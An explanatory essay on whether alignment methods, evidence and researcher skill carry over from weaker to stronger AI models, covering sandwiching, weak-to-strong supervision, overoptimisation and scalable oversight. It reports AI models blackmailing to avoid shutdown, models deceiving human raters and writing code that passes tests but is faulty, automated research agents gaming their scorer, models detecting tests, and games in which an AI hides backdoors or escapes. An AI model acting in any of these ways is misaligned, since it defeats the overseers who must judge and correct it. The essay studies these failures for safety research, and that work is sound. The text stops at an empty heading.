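# Transfer of techniques, evidence and research skill in AI alignment

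## What are the three claims?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Capability is what the system is able to do. A language model, which learns to produce text by training on a vast body of it, may have learned enough medicine to give sound health advice but still give poor advice because it was trained to write as a random internet user would. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turns this distinction into a practical test. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some extra training on good examples, makes it perform well. It is misaligned on that task if it is capable but performs poorly when someone simply asks.

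Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to narrow the gap. People rate a model's outputs, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of output they rate highly.

Iterative alignment means testing a model, fixing what fails and repeating this with each new, more capable generation. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early versions of the company's Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception in tests, most of which Anthropic mitigated before releasing the model in May 2025. The team then wrote training data against "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful conduct by a model acting on its own, such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. Starting with Sonnet 4.5, released that September, the measured rate of this conduct was essentially zero. Opus 4.5 followed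 in November and did better still in automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result.

Leike called all this alignment on "easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Alignment is harder when overseers cannot follow a model's work, and the extreme case is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Researchers cannot experiment on models that do not exist yet, so they study current models to learn how to make later ones safe. In a statement to a US Senate forum, Jared Kaplan argued on Anthropic's behalf that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, so researchers need to learn how safety methods and properties change as models grow.

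Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability does not jump suddenly relative to the computation, research effort and data that go into it. If that is right, developers can test a safety strategy at each step as capability rises and find the beliefs that turn out to be false, so they do not need a strategy that would work for an arbitrarily capable AI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that what researchers learn now stays relevant to the extent that future systems are scaled-up versions of present ones. By the same reasoning, he doubted that an approach with no sign of success on present models would succeed later.

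Others think that much of this work has little to do with superintelligence. In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett pointed out in *PSA* that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligent systems and most of the AI safety community does something more indirect. A commenter on *PSA* answered that "many of the techniques and lessons" from existing models would probably stay important. Another commenter described, without fully endorsing, the opposing view that what works on current systems is a poor guide to what will work on superintelligent ones. On this view, people who try to align current systems also drift towards approaches that depend on the model being weak.

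The phrase "techniques and lessons" combines separate things, since a technique may stop working while the lessons drawn from it remain valid. "Lessons" can itself mean either facts about models or skills people have acquired.

### Technique, evidence and skill

Each of the three claims concerns two models. The weak model is the one researchers studied. The strong model is a later, more capable one that somebody wants to draw a conclusion about.

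*Technique transfer* is the claim that a method that aligns the weak model also aligns the strong one. The claim is true for a given method and this pair of models if developers apply the method to the strong model and that model then pursues what they intend, to a standard they fixed beforehand. Using more data or raters in proportion to the model's size still counts as applying the method, but redesigning it after it has failed does not.

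*Evidence transfer* is the claim that an observation on the weak model should change one's beliefs about the strong one. Let H be a hypothesis about the strong model and E an observation on the weak one. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable E is if H is true than if H is false:

P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

If the ratio is 1, E does not change the probability of H. Otherwise, E is evidence, and it is stronger the further the ratio is from 1. This definition does not require any method to work on either model.

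*Skill transfer* is the claim that researchers who worked on weak models do better on strong ones than they would have without that experience. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the experience, so the practical comparison is with equally able researchers who lack it. Ability has to be matched because alignment teams hire selectively, and talented people might do well on a strong model whatever they had done before.

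An invented case shows how the claims differ. Suppose a team has a small model that is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with its users' mistakes. Asked neutrally whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model correctly says no. When a user first says that it is visible, the model agrees. The team writes 5,000 conversations in which half the users are mistaken, has raters reward replies that correct those users and don't contradict the others, and trains the model on the ratings. On new conversations, the model agrees with mistakes 4% of the time, down from 40%. An earlier attempt had failed because every user in the data was wrong, and the model learned to contradict everybody. Two years later, the company builds a model a hundred times larger.

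Someone who believes in technique transfer expects the same recipe to bring the large model's rate down to roughly 4% as well, including in subjects that the large model knows better than the raters do. A rate that stayed at 40% would refute the claim for this recipe and this pair. The claim would also fail if the large model corrected the mistakes that raters recognise but went along with the ones they share, since their ratings reward both. If the same raters also wrote the test, the score would still come out at 4%, and the team would wrongly believe that its technique had transferred.

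In an example of evidence transfer, the small model agreed with mistakes it was able to correct, and hypothesis H is that the large model, before any treatment, will do the same. If the small model's behavior is twice as probable when H is true as when H is false, someone who gave H a probability of one half should raise it to two thirds. To refute the claim that this evidence transfers, a critic would have to show that the behavior is equally probable whether or not H is true. That might be the case if the small model picked up the fault from a batch of customer-service transcripts, full of polite agreement, that nobody used to train the large one.

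A fair test of whether evidence transfers needs many pairs of small and large models. If results on the small models predict results on the large ones no better than chance, observations of that kind do not transfer. Showing that one large model is free of the fault would not be enough, because a fault in the small model can be evidence of one in the large model without guaranteeing it.

Testing skill transfer requires comparing people. Suppose the company gives the large model for three months each to the old team and to a group of equally able engineers who spent the same two years building search engines. If skill transfers, the old team should get further, perhaps because its members think early on to check whether the model contradicts everybody, or have learned to distrust a test written by the raters. That result would support the claim even if they abandoned the old recipe in the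 first week. If the newcomers do equally well, the old team's experience didn't help. If the old team does worse because it keeps looking for the small model's faults in a model that has different ones, its experience did harm.

### Cotra's list of benefits

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made an early case for alignment work on present models that distinguished between its benefits. In 2021 she proposed that researchers try to align what she called narrowly superhuman models, meaning any model with the potential to outperform some sizeable group of people at one particular task. Her example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It seemed to hold enough medical knowledge to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum, but users could not reliably get that advice out of it. Cotra asked how people with less medical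 knowledge than the model could train it to give its best advice, and how they would know when they had succeeded.

She restricted the proposal to "fuzzy" tasks, which nobody can score automatically. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was superhuman in a far stronger sense than GPT-3, but it made a poor case study because wins and losses already provide a precise training signal. A good project would find a training procedure that lets ordinary people teach a model to do a fuzzy task better than they could do it themselves. The researchers would then argue or demonstrate that the human effort need not grow much for a model ten or a hundred times bigger, and would look for any bad behaviour, such as lying, that had emerged. Making the model larger did not count, since the aim was to draw out ability the model already had.

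She suggested a near-term experimental design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They might first train a coding model with feedback from expert programmers, then try to reach the same performance using only people who cannot code, helped by whatever tools and procedures the researchers can devise. The non-experts stand in for humanity overseeing a model that knows more than any human, but here the researchers can have the experts check at the end whether the procedure worked.

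Bowman and colleagues ran the first test, in a simplified form. They gave people a chat assistant that often made mistakes and multiple-choice questions that were too hard for them. Some questions came from professional and academic exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to read. People working with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The experiment was small, with five participants for each of the two tasks and 100 questions per condition. The results leave out one participant per task, who scored higher unaided than the model did. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. This is decent evidence that researchers can study the problem on present models, but much weaker evidence that any particular procedure will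 work on a model that outperforms every expert.

Bowman and colleagues expected sandwiching experiments to yield two things, evidence about the problem and experience with many of its challenges. They distinguished both from the eventual goal, a technique reliable enough that non-experts get the job right on the first attempt with no expert to check them. Researchers still use sandwiching. *Confirmation bias* (2025), on the difficulties of having weaker systems supervise stronger ones, credits the idea to Cotra and traces a forerunner to work by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell in 2019. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people without expertise who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the model to build it.

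Cotra saw three ways this work could lower the risk from much more capable AI. The first was practical know-how and infrastructure. She thought that any successful approach would probably learn from human feedback in some way, and that its success would depend on many low-level details, such as which people to hire as judges, how to train them, how to word the questions, and how to combine conflicting answers. Most of this is skill transfer, but the infrastructure is a little different because a good platform for collecting feedback stays useful after everyone who built it has left.

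Her second path was a better AI situation in the run-up to superintelligence. If developers make each generation of models as helpful as it can be, people will enter the next stage with better forecasts, policy advice and research assistance, including help with alignment research itself. This path doesn't depend on any of the three claims, because the benefit comes from having aligned the weak models and would exist even if nothing about them carried over to strong ones.

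The third path was the chance of discovering or verifying a long-term solution. Cotra was unsure whether a single clean method that works at every scale exists. If it does, she argued, practical work would probably lead to it sooner, and experimenters could meanwhile test the proposals of more theoretical researchers and establish how hard the main problems are. Discovering a solution this way and then relying on it requires technique transfer, while confirming or ruling out parts of a proposal requires only evidence transfer, so this path depends on two of the claims. She estimated that it accounted for between a third and three quarters of the programme's total value, and rejected the view that it accounted for more than nine tenths.

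That estimate matters for her answer to the most serious objection she considered, the treacherous turn. A model might behave well during training because it understands that it is being trained, then cause catastrophic harm afterwards. Aligning GPT-3 on health advice would seem to do nothing about that. Cotra conceded that this was a weakness in her list of projects, but replied that the objection applies mainly to the third path. Know-how and good assistants would still be worth having even if the work produced no long-term solution. She also guessed that smaller, less dangerous treachery would appear first, so researchers could study it and what they learned could guide theory even if their own methods failed. This second reply is a claim about evidence, and it depends on small and large treachery having the same causes.

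Her first reply is sound but incomplete. Know-how and assistants help against a treacherous model only if someone uses them to find an answer to treachery before the first critical try, which is the first time anyone runs a system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

### The comments on her draft

Before publication, Cotra showed a draft to several researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit known for its pessimism about alignment.

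Hubinger was less convinced by the first two paths because he thought they were reasonably likely to happen anyway. His objection concerns the value of extra effort, so someone who fully believes in skill transfer could still make it. Cotra answered that the third path was also likely to happen by default, and that without a deliberate push much of the work would come a couple of years later.

Hubinger's other worry was about what kind of experience transfers. Getting a model to give good medical advice takes a lot of medicine-specific engineering, and he expected researchers to learn little about alignment from it. He compared it with Go, where people learn a lot about AI by solving the game with general methods but hardly anything by building in Go-specific tricks. He would rather have researchers work directly on getting models to tell people everything the models know. Cotra thought that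 a call for honest models would attract work on errors that people can easily spot, and would miss the cases where the model knows more than they do. Hubinger said he had not considered this and was now more convinced of her proposal, though he still feared it would lead to a lot of useless product engineering.

Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, gave sharply different answers to different parts of the draft. He wrote of a clean solution for all scales, "It's not possible. Not for us, anyways." He allowed that a textbook from the future might contain a simple method that works, but he doubted the field would find one in time. The field had taken decades to replace one elementary component of neural networks with a better one, and he expected it to face superhuman AI with the equivalent of the older component.

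He then singled out the two paragraphs in which Cotra made her general case for starting early. She argued there that people should get experience with the kind of thing they will eventually need to be good at, and that it is better to meet serious problems while models are too weak to do catastrophic harm and researchers have time to study them. Yudkowsky said he agreed with both but worried about how far behind humanity already was. This is consistent with his first answer because the clean solution is a matter of technique, while the two paragraphs are about skill and evidence. A reader who knew only the first answer would think he opposed the whole programme, and Cotra told him that his comments were far more positive than she had expected.

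His remarks on the treacherous turn follow the same pattern. He suggested that some idea of what a system is thinking internally would be a good start, because it would give people a few warning lights. These would provide evidence of danger but not a technique for preventing it. He did not call this a solution, and he expected that competition might push developers to continue despite the warnings.

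Yudkowsky was most critical of a passage in Cotra's appendix. She assumed that whatever helps less capable people match the judgement of more capable ones in a sandwiching experiment has a good chance of continuing to work once models surpass everyone. He saw some use in the experiments, since people who are hard to fool can check whether a method protects people who are easy to fool. But he wanted the assumption hedged very carefully. The method might have worked only because the model could not yet model human psychology in detail, or because the experimenters had applied little optimisation pressure. It might also have worked because the model met the same conditions in testing as in training, whereas a much smarter system would itself change the conditions around it. He wrote that researchers who report such a success should list the conditions in their experiment on which the result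 might depend.

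## When does a method that works on one model work on a stronger one?

Yudkowsky asked researchers to list the conditions on which a success might depend, but they first have to say what the method is. Suppose the team with the sycophantic model used its human ratings to build a reward model, a second network that predicts how raters would score a reply and can therefore grade millions of replies. When the large model arrives, the team could train it with that same network, repeat the procedure with new conversations and ratings to build a new network, or keep only the idea of learning from human ratings and work out the rest again. If the large model then behaves well, people will say in each case that the method transferred.

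The strictest form of transfer is reusing the trained component itself. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to estimate how likely a weak model's answer is to be right from the model's internal state as it finishes the answer. Trained on one set of multiple-choice questions, the network still worked on other multiple-choice sets, but it did worse when moved between formats, such as from multiple choice to chess puzzles. Moving it to a different model is harder still, because a network fitted to one model's internal state normally doesn't work on another's.

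A method can be retuned for a new setting and still count as the same method. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues moved methods from one dataset to another in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, their rule let them retune numerical settings but not add or remove any part of the method. This is close to the definition of technique transfer given earlier.

A general approach is looser still. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model helps train a stronger one, usually by supplying answers for it to learn from. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model only comments on the strong model's answers, and the strong model learns to produce, without the comments, the answers it gives after reading them. The two procedures serve the same purpose but share almost no steps.

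A technique transfers only if its specific recipe works on the stronger model. The broader approach can succeed even if that recipe fails, because a recipe nobody has written yet might work. A prediction about an approach is therefore more likely to be true than one about a recipe, but less useful to a developer. For example, the prediction that learning from human feedback will align a strong model is wrong only if every version of it fails. Cotra's guess about human feedback was of this kind, since it left the low-level details open. Finding those details for a new model takes trials on that model and people who are good at running them, so confidence in an approach is largely confidence in those people's skill.

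### What a method can silently depend on

The description of a method seldom includes the facts about the model and its supervisors that made the steps work. Those facts can change when a model is more capable, even if the steps stay the same.

RLHF, for example, needs raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters find this hard. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The evaluators approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by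 24.1 percentage points for answers and 18.3 for programs. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

The models were small and changed through training rather than added capability, so the experiment does not measure how the problem grows as models get stronger. There is still reason to expect it to grow, because ratings reward whatever convinces the rater, and a more capable model can convince people in more ways and produce work that takes longer to check. Expertise offers limited protection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who, when overseeing coding agents, assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. Existing detectors may not catch what raters miss either. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly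 picked out flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The method did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

Developers also rely on the model behaving in tests as it does in ordinary use. This can fail if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes when it is being tested. If the large model in the sycophancy example can tell the team's test conversations from real ones, training may teach it to correct users only in conversations that look like tests. The measured rate of agreement with mistakes would then fall to 4%, but the model would still agree with users' mistakes in ordinary use.

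*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) fitted simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. The classifiers separated test prompts from ordinary ones more cleanly in larger models. The researchers left out the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend. This is only moderate evidence that the condition fails with scale, because a model may represent the two kinds of prompt differently without acting differently on them. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

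Finally, a method may work only because the model was not optimised very hard. Training improves a model's score on some measure, such as a reward model's grade, that stands in for what developers want. Light optimisation improves both the score and performance on the real goal. With more, the score can keep rising while performance on the real goal gets worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this in an artificial setting where one reward model stood in for human raters and a second learned to imitate it imperfectly. The researchers trained language models to score well on the imitation and used the original to measure their true reward. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, true reward rises like the square root of the model's distance from its starting point, then declines.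 During the rise, going four times as far only doubles the gain. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models overoptimise more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four simulated environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for instance by enlarging them or training them longer. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) similarly found visible cheating only in models above a certain size. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found very similar amounts of overoptimisation in larger and smaller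 models. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap.

A more capable model is better both at doing the real task and at finding loopholes, so both patterns can hold, depending on which route to a high score is easier. The thresholds matter most for technique transfer, because a team whose models all fall below the threshold at which cheating appears sees no cheating and has no reason to guard against it. Reusing an old reward model is especially risky, since a strong model can produce kinds of output that were absent from the reward model's training data.

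### Weak teachers and strong students

Weak-to-strong supervision lets researchers study the first of these conditions, supervisors who can judge the work, without waiting for superhuman AI. A small model replaces the non-experts in Cotra's sandwiching design, and a larger model represents the AI that people will find hard to supervise. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on the correct answers. That copy's score, the ceiling, estimates what the student can do with perfect supervision.

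Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and gets 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A student that copies the teacher exactly, including its errors, has a PGR of 0.

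The student can beat its teacher because it may already know how to do the task. The labels then only have to indicate which task people want, and a student that has understood this can ignore some of the teacher's errors. The student's prior knowledge also makes PGR easy to misread. In one comparison by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the teacher scored 52.6% on general-knowledge questions, the ceiling was 87.0%, and the student scored 79.4% before any training, which is already a PGR of 0.78. They therefore measured improvement from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's, which is better when the student starts far ahead.

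Burns and colleagues worked with models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, typically recovered about half the performance gap. When they changed the training objective to reward the student for keeping its own confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, and for a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Results were worst for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Students recovered roughly 10% on this task, and almost never more than 20%, even when the gap between teacher and student was small.

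The same method gave good, declining or poor results depending on the task, with the poor results on the task closest to alignment work. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work. They also tried crossing a large gap between teacher and student in small steps, with each student teaching a slightly larger one. This helped on chess, hardly helped on the language tasks and did nothing for predicting preferences.

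"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why even its good results might be too optimistic. A future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may find human errors easy to imitate, whereas GPT-4 had little practice imitating small language models. The pretraining data also contained human-level work on many of the test tasks, so the student had already seen the kind of performance the researchers were trying to bring out, but no model's training data will contain superhuman performance.

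Later methods close much more of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used their network to keep only the teacher's most trustworthy answers and trained students on them. They tested eight combinations of teacher and student on general-knowledge questions. Compared with training on correct answers, the results were statistically indistinguishable in five combinations, better in one and worse in two. The method needs correct answers to related questions to train the network. Researchers can often get these from easier problems, but they then have to hope that the signs of a right answer are the same on harder ones.

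The size of the gap between teacher and student still matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains when both had 7 billion parameters than when a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher taught a 7-billion-parameter student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which success requires that the teacher be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is correct, and that the student not train on the teacher's labels for too long. Burns and colleagues had already found that, across large gaps, students often improved at first and then got worse with more training as they began to learn the teacher's mistakes, even before completing one pass through the data.

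### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the results, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues described them in full. The study used nine automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments. All nine were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea, such as reweighting the data. They shared a forum and a code store, and a remote server returned a PGR for any predictions they submitted.

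The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better, similar to the task on which Burns and colleagues got their worst results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

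Both figures need some qualification. The humans were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the data used for the final score had guided their search. Some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best, or by changing one prediction at a time and using the score to work out the correct label. In the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified such entries, which are another example of overoptimisation, in this case of PGR. The researchers had not predicted any of them.

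Results on new data are therefore more informative. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied the two best methods from the chat task, without changing any component, to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. The researchers traced that failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

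They next tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. Performance rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one of several top ideas, with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. The failure is therefore not direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

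This method first prompts the untrained student to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the student leans each way. It then estimates how often the teacher mislabels each kind of example, and combines the teacher's label with the student's leaning to estimate the probability that each reply is better. The student trains on these probabilities, and its improved predictions are used in another round of estimates. This requires the student to have clear leanings at the outset. On the production data, Sonnet 4's leanings were too weak to correct many labels, which helps explain what went wrong.

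Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspected that they had failed to draw out what the model knew. They had only asked it to choose A or B in a single token, and letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. They also thought the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked with, and would transfer only where those features were present again. The failure on code supports this. That method also needed good first guesses from the student, and it failed on the same small model as soon as the guesses got worse, which shows that a method can stop working even when the model is no more capable.

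This single trial is limited evidence because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once, and the researchers tested one method in one form. The true gain may have been too small to detect rather than zero. The trial does show that a high PGR on a small pair of models is not enough for a developer to expect a method to work in production. In August 2026, Anthropic reported other agent-made methods that stayed effective on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on.

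### New tasks and new models

When a method fails on a strong model, the cause may be the tasks rather than the model. Developers usually give a strong model different tasks, and the method might have failed on those with the weak model too. To separate the two causes, a researcher needs four results, from the weak and the strong model on both the old and the new tasks. OpenAI's attempt to repeat a result from a smaller model provides enough of these results to show why the distinction matters.

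The original result came from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that language models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of these models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on multiple-choice questions about such situations, and from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents in the training data. The benefit persisted after the models learned to act as chat assistants, and most of it remained when the documents appeared only in midtraining, the last tenth of the basic training.

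OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The team trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

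On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than before. In chat tests covering topics such as deception and harmful advice, the copies trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. On one benchmark, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better. In agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks and could cheat or secretly break rules, the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggested that reading about misalignment of any kind might make the subject more salient to a model and help it learn good behaviour later, but had no firm explanation.

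Part of the effect transferred to a new model, but there it failed to generalise to new tasks. The agentic results alone do not show that the method breaks on larger models. Tice and colleagues did not run those agentic tests on their small models, so the effect may have been just as narrow there. OpenAI also used a different kind of later training, which could have weakened the effect at any model size.

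Anthropic's April study is missing different results. Its best method generalised to mathematics and coding on the original small student, but the researchers tested a different method on Sonnet 4. Neither case provides all four results for one method, and without them a failure on the strong model cannot be attributed to its strength.

### Wider gaps between overseer and model

Technique transfer to superintelligence would have to cross a far wider gap than any in these experiments. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role, on the scale that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

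1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below the adversary therefore wins one game in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The relationship differed between games. In debate, where two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks one, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. In the game where an adversary hides a fault in a program, the adversary gained more from general ability than the overseer did. Stronger adversaries were more likely to write a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

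From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues calculated the prospects of a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and five steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall chance of 59%. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these chances of success:

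| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players who the hidden adversary is | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random is right half the time in debate, so debate's large lead over the other methods is less impressive than it looks. The chances of successful oversight generally fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

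The percentages deserve little weight because the researchers prompted the models to act as adversaries, the games are much simpler than real oversight, and the calculation extends straight lines and treats the steps as independent. The differences in slope are more useful because they indicate that a wider gap damages some kinds of oversight more than others, and that developers should look for kinds in which the overseer gains more from general ability than the adversary does.

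Debate may keep working on stronger models under the right conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker judge assessed a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem, along with the model's defence of it. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticisms instead of just repeating them. The three pairs that improved were also the most capable.

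A condition like this is useful because developers can check it on a strong model before they rely on the method. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) identifies another, which is whether a model's written reasoning properly supports its answers before training. When rewards were scarce or unreliable, the models that met this condition learned to reason better, while the others memorised their training problems.

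Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their check also requires problems with known answers, because without them nobody can tell whether the critic is better than the judge. Programming and logic have many such problems. But if a model that outperforms all its reviewers writes a research plan, a developer would have to assume that a critic that did well on code also does well on the plan. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether it would.

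## When is an observation on a weak model evidence about a strong one?

A critic's record on code is some evidence of how it will judge a research plan, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the odds of a hypothesis after an observation are its earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false.

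In the earlier example of the sycophantic model, hypothesis H is that the large model, before any treatment, will agree with its users' mistakes. The team starts by giving H a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1. It then observes E, that the small model agrees with mistakes, which has a probability of 0.9 if H is true. How much E should raise the probability of H now depends on how probable E is if H is false. If small models seldom agree with mistakes when their larger successors don't, that probability might be 0.3. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 3, so the odds rise to 3 and the probability of H to 0.75. But perhaps nearly all small models agree with mistakes, because they haven't learned the facts well enough to stick to them. The probability of E if H is false might then be 0.8, which makes the ratio 1.125 and the probability of H only about 0.53.

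The small model might also have stood firm, and that result has a ratio of its own:

| Probability of E if H is false | Probability of H if the small model gives way | Probability of H if it stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

In the second row, finding the fault hardly changes the team's opinion, but not finding it would have changed it a good deal.

An observation that moves the probability of a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.53 does transfer, strictly speaking, but it is nearly useless. People who disagree about whether a result "transfers" could usually make more progress by each stating how likely they think the result would be if the hypothesis were false. Nobody can measure that probability for a model that does not exist yet, but a rough range is often enough. A team that thinks the result is between 2 and 5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true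 as if it is false should raise its probability for the hypothesis from 0.5 to between 0.67 and 0.83.

Weak observations can also accumulate, because the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply. Five observations with a ratio of 1.125 each would raise the team's probability for H from 0.5 to 0.64. But the observations must be independent given H, and five small models that learned from the same text and the same raters provide closer to one observation than five.

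Drug testing gives examples of such ratios. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* (Bailey and Balls, 2019) starts with a drug that has a 70% chance of being harmless to people. By its analysis of more than 3,000 drugs, a clean result in an animal raises that chance to 74% on average, and in monkeys to 70.4%. Bailey works for a group that campaigns against animal testing, but a study by industry scientists supports a similar conclusion. Its average ratios were 2.9 when the animals fell ill and about 1.5 when they did not. With those ratios, illness in the animals raises the chance of harm to people from 30% to 55%, while a clean result raises the chance of safety from 70% to about 78%.

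The industry scientists drew a more favourable conclusion because they relied on a different number, the share of drugs with clean animal results that then proved harmless in people. That share was high mainly because most drugs that reach human trials have already passed many other checks. The same mistake is possible with AI. If 19 in 20 large models are free of some fault, a test that every small model passes will predict correctly 19 times in 20, even though its likelihood ratio is 1 and passing it is therefore no evidence about the large model.

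### Shared causes

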